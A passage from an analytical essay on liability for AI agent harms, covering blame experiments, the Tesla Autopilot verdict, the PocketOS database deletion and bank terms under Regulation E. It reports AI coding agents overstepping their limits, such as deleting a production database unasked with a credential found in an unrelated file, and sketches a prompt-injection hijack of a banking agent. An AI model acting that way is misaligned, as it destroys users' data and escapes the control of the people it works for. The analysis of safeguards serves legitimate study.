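Many people would object that responsibility begins earlier, with the decision to delegate. A driver who falls asleep has no control during the crash, but they chose to keep driving while tired. Similarly, the workshop chose to let software pay its bills when it could have kept a person in the job, and it saves the bookkeeper's wages. An employer generally has to pay for a careless employee's mistakes at work, even if the employer wasn't there at the time. If those who delegate did not answer for the results, they would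 delegate too much and check too little.

This is a good argument, and it probably means that most users bear some responsibility. How much depends on what the user knew and whether they had a real choice. The safety driver in Tempe did not write Uber's software or disable the Volvo's brakes, and a bookkeeper whose employer installs an agent is in a similar position. The argument also applies to the supplier, which chose to release the product and profits from it. It is a better reason to make someone pay than to blame them, since an employer who compensates a customer for an employee's mistake may have done nothing wrong.

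### Experiments on shared blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people blame machines less than humans. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a backup who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100.

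When only one driver had made a mistake, participants put most of the blame there. In the first two studies the driver at fault scored about 60 points more than the other, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. The driver who had done nothing wrong still scored about 19 to 25 points. When both had made mistakes, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine. The difference came largely from leniency towards the machine, as the average scores for the car and its maker show:

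| Who was driving when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian | Blame on the machine, first study | Blame on the machine, second study |
|---|---|---|
| A machine alone | not tested | 75.6 |
| A machine, with a machine as backup | 68.0 | not tested |
| A machine, with a human as backup | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| A human, with a machine as backup | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the first study, the machine's score was 11 to 15 points lower when a human shared control, even though the actions that led to the crash were identical. Whether the human was the main driver or the backup made no consistent difference across the studies.

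The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In five studies, participants always blamed the human more than the automated system when both had made mistakes, but the gap ranged from 17.5 points down to 2.6 in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants.

These results support only part of Elish's argument. A human's presence seems to reduce the blame people place on the machine. But participants put far less blame on a human who had done nothing wrong, and the humans they blamed most had a clear chance to prevent the death. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people divide blame between two parties at fault than of how they treat someone who had little control.

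The distinction matters for the design of agents. If an agent asks the bookkeeper to approve a payment to the wrong account, and the bookkeeper glances at the screen and clicks "approve", both have made a mistake, whereas only the machine has if it pays without asking. Judging by the experiments, that click could reduce the blame on the supplier even if the bookkeeper had no practical way to spot the error. But the experiments used hypothetical car crashes, not software, and people may not react to a lost $4,800 as they would to a death.

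Awad and colleagues concluded that if jurors react like their participants, lawsuits may put too little pressure on carmakers to fix their software, and national rules may work better. Britain has since taken that approach with its law on self-driving cars.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a jury had to divide the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

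In its defence, Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. This defence had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the victims in this case were bystanders, and the judge ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective whatever McGee had done.

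The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had left out three safety features: a block on using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Only the manufacturer could build these controls. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of them was standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused other accidents. It adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash.

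The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set the compensation for the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Reuters (2025) noted that McGee would not pay his 67% share because he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Tesla, which bore a third of the fault, owed $243 million in total.

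Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. Most US states bar claims by people who bear most of the fault, so a driver found 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla in those states. A user who sues over damage from their own agent would be in the driver's position, not the bystander's. If that user lost $50,000 and was also found 67% at fault, they would get $16,500 in a state that only reduces the award and nothing in a state with the bar, even before a court considered the contract.

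In October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data from the car that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Users of AI agents may have similar difficulty obtaining the supplier's logs.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation.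 The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

The verdict is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. McGee could have watched the road and used the brake, but he did neither because he was looking for a phone, so 67% of the blame was hardly too much. His mistake also did not protect the manufacturer. One jury cannot disprove the worry about lenient jurors, but unlike newspaper readers in 1979 and 2009, these jurors heard weeks of argument about how the car might have been designed.

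### From blame to contract terms

The aviation regulation is the closest parallel to an attribution clause because it also assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. But the same sentence that makes the pilot responsible gives them "final authority". Pilots also have training, a licence and the right to refuse to take off. SpaceXSI's consumer terms make users responsible without giving them comparable authority.

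Other parts of the parallel are weaker. Elish's operators were employees at work, while most people who accept an agent's terms have chosen the product and benefit from it. Contracts also assign liability, which is different from blame. An insurer pays for a house fire without being blamed for it, and a supplier can say that its terms likewise only settle who bears a cost. Proof that a user had no control may therefore clear them of blame but leave them liable. However, a clause that only allocates cost needs a justification based on cost, such as evidence that the user is the least-cost avoider.

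Contracts can also be harsher than public opinion. A sudden loss, such as when an agent deleted the software company PocketOS's database, fits Elish's pattern fairly well, because people immediately ask why nobody stopped it. An agent that quietly corrupts a firm's records for six months is more like the Therac-25, whose radiation technicians escaped blame because investigators found the real fault. The press might well blame the software for the corrupted records, but the consumer terms of Anthropic or SpaceXSI make the user responsible for the agent's actions whatever investigators find.

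## The PocketOS database deletion and what user controls achieve

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Four companies had some power to prevent the loss. PocketOS chose and ran the agent, Cursor. Anysphere made Cursor, and Anthropic supplied its model, Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, stored the data. PocketOS's founder and Railway both published detailed accounts within days, which makes it possible to check the five operational controls against a real accident.

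### Nine seconds

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk hosted by Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

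To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that programs use to send commands to a service. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent sent Railway a single command with the token and the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

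The volume held the production database, which customers were using. It also held Railway's backups of that database, so those disappeared too. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This "confession", which many news reports led with, is weak evidence of the cause. A model writes an explanation of its own behaviour the way it writes anything else, from the text it has been given, which by then included the rules, the command and Crane's question. The command, which both Crane and Railway published, is better evidence.

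The reply does help show how weak the written rules were. It quoted two of them. One was never to guess. The other was not to run destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked. Crane says this second rule is consistent with Cursor's standard instructions. Neither rule mentions cloud storage, and even one that did would not have blocked the command if the model failed to follow it. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

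### Recovery and fault

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. His post about the incident had more than 6.8 million views by the following Thursday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

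On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper told ABC News that the recovery took his team 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failures and natural disasters. Neither company's account explains why the recovery started more than a day late.

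Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, though Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* says only "apparently in full". PocketOS and its customers still lost a weekend to emergency work, and purely financial losses of this kind are often hard to recover except under a contract.

Crane at first blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Some readers replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he answered, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He later accepted part of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes. But he also compared PocketOS to a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist.

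Railway conceded less. Abdelwahab admits that its process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the quickest route gave the customer more access than the job needed. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which attributes its actions to the customer, as an attribution clause would. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib reports no answer from either.

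### Which company had which control

| Control | PocketOS | Cursor | Anthropic | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Could keep the token off the computer, pick a narrower one, or make the agent ask before running commands | Could block or question risky commands | Could train the model to stop and ask | Could narrow the tokens and require confirmation |
| See | Had the command afterwards | Handled the command before it ran | Text going into and out of the model, at most | A valid request that looked like any other program's |
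| Stop | No realistic chance within nine seconds | Only before sending the command | Only before the model finished writing the command | Could have delayed the deletion |
| Undo | A three-month-old backup | None | None | Recent backups |
| Configure or keep stable | Chose the model and wrote project rules | Set the default modes and standard instructions | Decided how the model behaved | Decided what a delete command did |

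PocketOS had more ways to limit the agent than Crane suggested in his first post. He wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower tokens, including one that covers a single project and can be restricted to one environment. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the loss. But these tokens differ mainly in how much of an account they can access, and Abdelwahab describes none that can only change web addresses. If PocketOS needed to change addresses on its live service, even the narrowest token might have been able to delete the live volume. Crane's broader complaint, that customers could not restrict a token to one type of operation, is therefore still mostly valid.

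Railway also had a feature called Guardrails, which lets a customer's administrators disable certain actions for other staff. At the time it covered only two actions, both related to making a service publicly reachable, so PocketOS could not have used it to prevent the volume's deletion.

Cursor's users could make the agent ask before every terminal command by switching off automatic running. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor deleted all my files and programs on windows 2 times*, a user who had lost files learned that terminal commands could get round Cursor's file protections and was advised to change this setting. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had automatic running on. If it did, PocketOS had given up its chance to refuse the command. Otherwise, somebody probably approved it.

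Customers can't build some limits themselves. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that the computer's operating system enforces. OpenAI says this means the user isn't "just trusting the agent's intentions". A sandbox with no internet access would have blocked the request to Railway whatever the model wrote. But many useful tasks need the internet, and the user has to open the sandbox for them.

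Cursor has since added a similar check. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the user's approved list run immediately, other commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a language model reviews the rest. This mode was the default by June 2026, but according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), Cursor's documentation now describes the approved lists and the reviewing model as best-effort protection, not hard security boundaries. Cursor's terms largely leave the risk of relying on them with the customer.

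### The cheapest precaution

Railway probably had the cheapest way to prevent the loss. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but when a program sent the same instruction, Railway deleted the data immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May, a week after the accident, that the 48-hour delay now applied to both.

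Suppose a volume costs $10 a month to store, so keeping it for two more days costs about 67 cents. If a mistaken deletion costs the customer $20,000, the Learned Hand test favours the delay whenever

P > $0.67 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 1 in 30,000

where P is the share of deletions that are mistakes. The true share is almost certainly higher. Programmers also had to write the code, but Railway had already written it once for the website and could spread the cost over all its customers.

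PocketOS, too, could have taken a cheap precaution by keeping a recent copy of the database with another company. That would also have protected it against fire, theft or Railway going bankrupt. Crane reasonably objects that Railway was selling backups that disappeared along with the original, but he also quotes Railway's documentation warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS should probably have read that page, since its customers cannot operate without its data.

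The narrower token would have been free, but customers who don't know they need one won't choose it. Railway knew what its tokens could do and could have put a warning next to the button. PocketOS's mistake was common among small software companies, which is a reason for suppliers to design their products with it in mind.

Anthropic was furthest from the accident and could not have known what was on the volume, but it did know how the model tended to fail. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens, and separately lists the mistake of treating something shared as if it were only for testing. Both happened at PocketOS within seconds of each other. Anthropic says it had documented such overeager behaviour in the system card, or safety report, for Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. It has built a check for this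 behaviour into its own coding product, Claude Code, but PocketOS was running the model through Cursor.

On these facts, PocketOS deserves a real share of the blame, mainly for the missing backup. Railway deserves at least as much, because it alone could make deletion reversible and had already done so on its website. Cursor was the last company that could have held back the command before it left PocketOS's computer. PocketOS is only partly a moral crumple zone, because it had some control and made mistakes, but other companies had the most effective controls and had not made them available.

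### Replit, Amazon and a newer model

A similar accident had happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. The Information cites it as a warning of how much damage an agent can do. Replit supplied the agent and ran the service it worked on, so one company had the controls that Cursor and Railway later divided between them in the PocketOS case. No outside cloud host could share the blame, and the customer depended even more on a single supplier. The Information also reports that Rubrik, which helps businesses recover data after cyberattacks, has been testing an "undo" button for malfunctioning agents, so customers may soon be able to buy the missing control from a third party.

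Amazon reportedly blamed user error for a December 2025 outage linked to Kiro, its own coding agent. Amazon was the user, the agent's supplier and the cloud host. If an employee gave Kiro too much access, Amazon had also decided how much access the employee could give. "User error" may accurately describe the last step, but any such error was made inside the company that held all five controls.

Better models have not removed the problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer in this case had given the agent unlimited permissions, and the backups restored only part of the data.

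### How carefully people read permission requests

The most common user control is the permission request. The agent proposes a command, the software pauses and displays it, and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

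A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To find out whether people are reading the requests, a researcher has to insert one they should refuse. In an experiment Anthropic paid for, a research company hired 1,053 testers to write code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

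So a user's click on "approve" is weak evidence that the user understood the command. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, not much less than the 97% of all commands that real users approve. A log of the approval therefore looks much the same whether or not the user checked the command. It proves that the user had a chance to refuse, but it is poor evidence that the user could realistically have prevented the harm.

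The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own databases may do better. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, while the one at PocketOS was a line of code with the word "volumeDelete" and a string of characters that did not show which environment it would affect. A tired developer might easily have approved it.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to criticise manual approval, because the company was about to replace it. But others hold a similar view of permission requests. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough requests, though they were writing for Cursor, a competitor with much the same incentive. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that frequent requests to click "OK" will not produce safe behaviour.

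People seem to be more careful with decisions they can understand. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for a whole task, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Many of the rejections were probably about style or efficiency rather than safety. Even so, a developer who reads "delete the storage volume and create a new one" is much more likely to object than one who sees the equivalent code.

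### Automatic approval

Many users switch permission requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. These users chose less control, which is a fair argument for holding them responsible for what follows, though a weaker one if they would otherwise have had to read hundreds of requests a day.

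Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another setting. A second model, the classifier, reviews each risky action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. The supplier therefore now does most of the approving in the user's place, but its consumer terms still make the user responsible for the agent's actions.

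The classifier did far better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the total only to 943 and let 110 through. Willison points out that the 11% the classifier missed is still a lot of dangerous commands.

Results from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions.

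In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. A court would also have to decide what the user had authorised under the narrower sentence in SpaceXSI's terms, which covers only actions "you direct". A supplier whose own software cannot reliably determine this is in a weak position to insist that the user authorised everything.

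Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if they review a few such changes carefully, but Anthropic's own experiment gives little reason to think most people will.

Suppliers have trouble controlling agents on their own systems too. Anthropic's staff have recorded agents deleting shared branches of code, uploading an engineer's access token and trying to alter a live database. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of processes, and would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of chips if auto mode had not stopped it. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in 2026, including one in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

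### Supervision by interruption

Someone could object that approval rates measure the wrong thing. A manager who trusts an employee doesn't approve each email but steps in when something looks wrong, and experienced users may treat agents the same way. An Anthropic study from February 2026 supports this. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, and the longest sessions ran for more than 40 minutes without a break. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, reports that interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

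This is a good reason not to treat every user of automatic approval as negligent. A developer who lets an agent work for 20 minutes and stops it when it starts editing the wrong file has real control. But the study counted interruptions without showing whether they came at the right moments. A user may interrupt because the agent is slow or they have changed their mind.

Interruption also works only if the user can react before the harm is done. It suits tasks that go wrong gradually, with each step visible on the screen. PocketOS lost its database to a single command, and by the time anyone could have read the command and tried to stop it, only Railway could have helped.

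Staufer and colleagues found that once a user gave a task to Perplexity's Comet or to Browser Use, two agents that operate a web browser, the user had no easy way to intervene until the agent finished. Several business platforms start agents automatically when an email arrives or a record changes, so there may be nobody watching to interrupt them.

### What developers disclose

A customer could try to allow for these weaknesses by choosing a safer product, but developers publish little safety information to compare. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents they studied and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share missing was highest for business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information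 about testing by outsiders.

The findings on limits matter most for an accident like the one at PocketOS. Only nine agents had documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation, and another nine had no documented safeguards. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally made safeguards optional and left customers to set them up. Some products may be safer than their documentation suggests, and only four companies replied to the researchers with substantive comments. But a buyer comparing products must rely on the same documentation.

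More disclosure would not have been enough to save PocketOS. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight categories, and Anthropic had described the overeager behaviour of Opus 4.6 in its system card. But a small company using Cursor would have had to read section 6.2 of that card, a technical report by its supplier's supplier, and work out that the warning applied to an old token in an unrelated file.

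## Bank terms that make customers liable for AI agents

An agent with a customer's bank password can usually read statements, pay bills and send money to strangers, which is much the same sweeping access that the Railway token gave Cursor at PocketOS. In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest US banks began blocking outside agents, and some rewrote their terms to make customers who let one in anyway liable for what it did. Bank customers have one advantage over PocketOS, because US federal law has limited consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers since the late 1970s. Lawyers have not settled whether that law protects someone whose own agent goes wrong.

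### Citi's agreement

In November, Citi (2026) added a Section H to its online user agreement on "third-party" AI agents, meaning agents that Citi does not supply. The section defines an agent as software or other technology that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for customers or on their instructions. This definition is much broader than the usual one. Taken literally, it covers a bookkeeping program that logs in every night to download a statement.

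Citi cautions customers against using AI agents. If a customer gives an agent their login details or other access to the account, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. The same applies to anyone who later obtains those details. So if hackers steal the password from the agent's supplier and empty the account, the theft counts as authorised by the customer under Citi's contract.

Customers are also responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds the authority they gave it. Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent's actions were valid, even if they contradict the customer's instructions. Customers must monitor the agent themselves, but Section H provides no log, spending limit or separate login to help them do so. Citi can cut off any agent at any time without notice.

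The sentence about misread instructions ends with "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", an awkward phrase that presumably means consumer protection law prevails. Citi left this exception out of the sentence on leaked passwords. The omission makes little difference for consumers, because a federal statute binds a bank even if the contract doesn't mention it.

Much of this is not new. An older version of the agreement, Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, had no section on AI, but Citi already treated any access with valid codes as "duly authorized". Section H mainly prevents customers from arguing that a machine's mistakes are different from a person's.

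Citi has another safeguard for funds transfers requested online, a security procedure that may involve a phone call or a code. This could stop a hijacked agent that has only the password. But Citi says the procedure is not meant to catch errors in an instruction. It also warns that the receiving bank may go by the account number even if it doesn't match the name, so the furniture workshop's misdirected $4,800 could pass every check.

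### Other banks' terms and restrictions

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026 and are worded more gently than Citi's. According to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), requests that come through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The customer has to manage the tool's access, and the bank can block it. Wells Fargo goes further than Citi in one respect, because a customer who lets another person use the account also answers for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. Citi's Section H does not apply to Citi's own tools.

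PNC and Citizens, two large regional banks, have made similar changes to their terms. They followed JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

The restrictions on access came first. By 19 October four of the biggest US banks were turning away customers' agents at the login page, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Agents could still see account information, but they could not move money on their own. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, gives more detail on three banks:

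- **Citi** does not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions on its platforms. Customers can still give some open banking providers, companies that retrieve account data with the customer's consent, limited read-only access.
- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. It wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.
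- **JPMorgan Chase** said on its third-quarter results call that it would also block agents from client accounts.

Citi does not let agents in, but Section H still covers what they do once inside, probably because blocking them is hard. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser with the customer's password can look very much like the customer. Section H matters mainly when an agent gets past the block, and it then puts the cost on the customer, even though Citi was the one trying to keep the agent out.

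### How Regulation E works

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card and online bill payments. They do not cover business accounts or most wire transfers.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the "access device" (a card, password or other way into the account), that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

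The consumer's share of an unauthorised loss then depends on how quickly they report it:

| When the consumer reports | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or password was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days |

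The higher amounts apply only to money that a prompt report would have saved. Carelessness does not increase the consumer's liability. Even someone who writes their PIN on their debit card keeps the $50 limit, according to the official commentary on the regulation. A bank therefore can't argue that a customer should pay because giving a password to an agent was foolish, and has to argue instead that the transfer was authorised.

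Two other rules conflict with Section H. A bank must investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer, usually within ten business days, or within 45 days if it puts the money back in the meantime. In a dispute over liability, the bank must also prove that the transfer was authorised. The Act does not let consumers sign away these rights, so Citi cannot use its terms to avoid investigating a consumer's claim.

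### A hijacked agent and $5,000

Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank password so it can pay the household bills. The agent opens a web page where a criminal has hidden instructions, a trick called prompt injection. The agent follows them, gets past the bank's block and sends the criminal $5,000.

If the transfer is unauthorised, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank covers the other $4,950. If this is the only payment, the limit stays at $50 even if the customer takes three weeks to report it, because an earlier report could not have stopped a transfer that had already happened. But if the customer knows about the theft on Monday and doesn't report it, and the criminal takes another $5,000 the following Monday, the customer's share of the $10,000 loss rises to $500.

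If the banks are right that the customer authorised the transfer by handing over the password, the customer loses the whole $5,000 instead of $50. The customer could try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, but a liability cap like Anthropic's would leave them with nearly all of the loss.

The banks' reading has some official support. According to the commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives an access device and authority to someone "such as a family member or co-worker" is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorised. If an agent counts as such a person, Citi's clause on exceeding authority restates the law. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, argues in a white paper on payments by agents that the general limit on consumers' losses "may not apply when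 agents are involved". The association presents this as a gap in the rules, even though banks would benefit from it.

But the comment is about people. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could reply that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent. That argument is plausible if the company stores the password on its servers, but much less so if the agent runs on the customer's laptop and nobody else sees the password.

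One could also treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser. Then a misread instruction looks like the customer's own mistake, like mistyping an account number, and Regulation E offers little help. A hijacking looks more like malware taking over someone's online banking, where the thief starts the transfer without any authority from the customer. The commentary on Regulation E also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or password from the consumer by fraud or robbery.

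So the banks probably have a stronger case for holding customers liable when an agent makes a mistake than when a criminal takes it over. Citi's clause on leaked passwords seems the hardest to reconcile with the regulation, because a customer who trusts one company with a password does not obviously authorise anyone who steals it from that company.

No court or agency appears to have applied the comment to an AI agent. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), an interview with the association's head of policy, Kelvin Chen, says "No one has a clean answer yet." Backbase, which sells software to banks, adds that the gap "sits with the bank, not the customer". Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, also thinks purchases by agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation. The banks may have written their clauses because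 they feared losing a dispute over who is liable.

According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, financial services lawyers expect litigation. Clear precedents may still come slowly, because bank terms can send disputes to private arbitration. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, for example, customers agree to arbitrate most disputes and give up class actions.

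### Two rules that depend on the bank's security

Regulation E asks who had authority. Two other payment rules also look at what the bank did to protect the account.

US businesses mostly fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Section 4A-202 applies when a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If an order passes the checks, the business may have to bear the loss even if it never authorised the payment. But the procedure must be "commercially reasonable", and the bank must prove that it followed it and acted in good faith. If the procedure was not reasonable, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment.

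In two court cases over stolen funds, the loss fell on the party that could have used a better control and did not. In 2009 thieves took about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank looked at the warnings. A federal appeals court held in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) another appeals court sided with the bank. Thieves had stolen $440,000, but the customer had turned down the bank's offer of a system that required a second employee to approve each transfer.

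Citi's customers "acknowledge and agree" that its security procedures are commercially reasonable. A judge need not accept this, because section 4A-202 makes reasonableness a question of law and largely stops banks from changing the rule by contract. Citi also states that customers who don't use its mobile app are declining an additional security procedure. Citi seems to have written that statement with cases like *Choice Escrow* in mind, since a business that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to a weaker one has little basis to object later.

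Article 4A gives banks a good reason to improve their checks, but a business that uses an agent may still bear the whole loss from a theft. Even when the bank's security is reasonable, a business can get its money back by proving that the thief did not get in through the business's staff, its systems or information from a source it controlled. It probably cannot prove that if the thief hijacked the agent that held its password.

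The European Union gives payers stronger protection. Its second Payment Services Directive (2015) generally requires "strong customer authentication" for online payments. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online transfer, the bank must also tie the approval to the exact amount and recipient.

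If the bank does not require strong authentication, which it may skip for some payments, such as small ones, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. If the bank does require it, the customer may have to pay up to €50, or the full loss if they were grossly negligent. A bank might well call it grossly negligent to give an agent both a password and access to the phone that receives authentication codes.

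The table compares the rules for the same theft of $5,000 or €5,000. It assumes the customer gave no authority beyond what the banks infer from the customer handing over the password.

| Rule and circumstances | Customer's loss |
|---|---|
| Regulation E, transfer unauthorised and reported promptly | $50 at most |
| Regulation E, on the banks' reading | $5,000 |
| Section 4A-202, bank's security not commercially reasonable | $0 |
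| Section 4A-202, security reasonable and the thief came in through the business's agent | $5,000 |
| EU rule, bank did not require strong authentication | €0 |
| EU rule, bank required it and the customer was not grossly negligent | €50 at most |
| EU rule, bank required it and the customer was grossly negligent | €5,000 |

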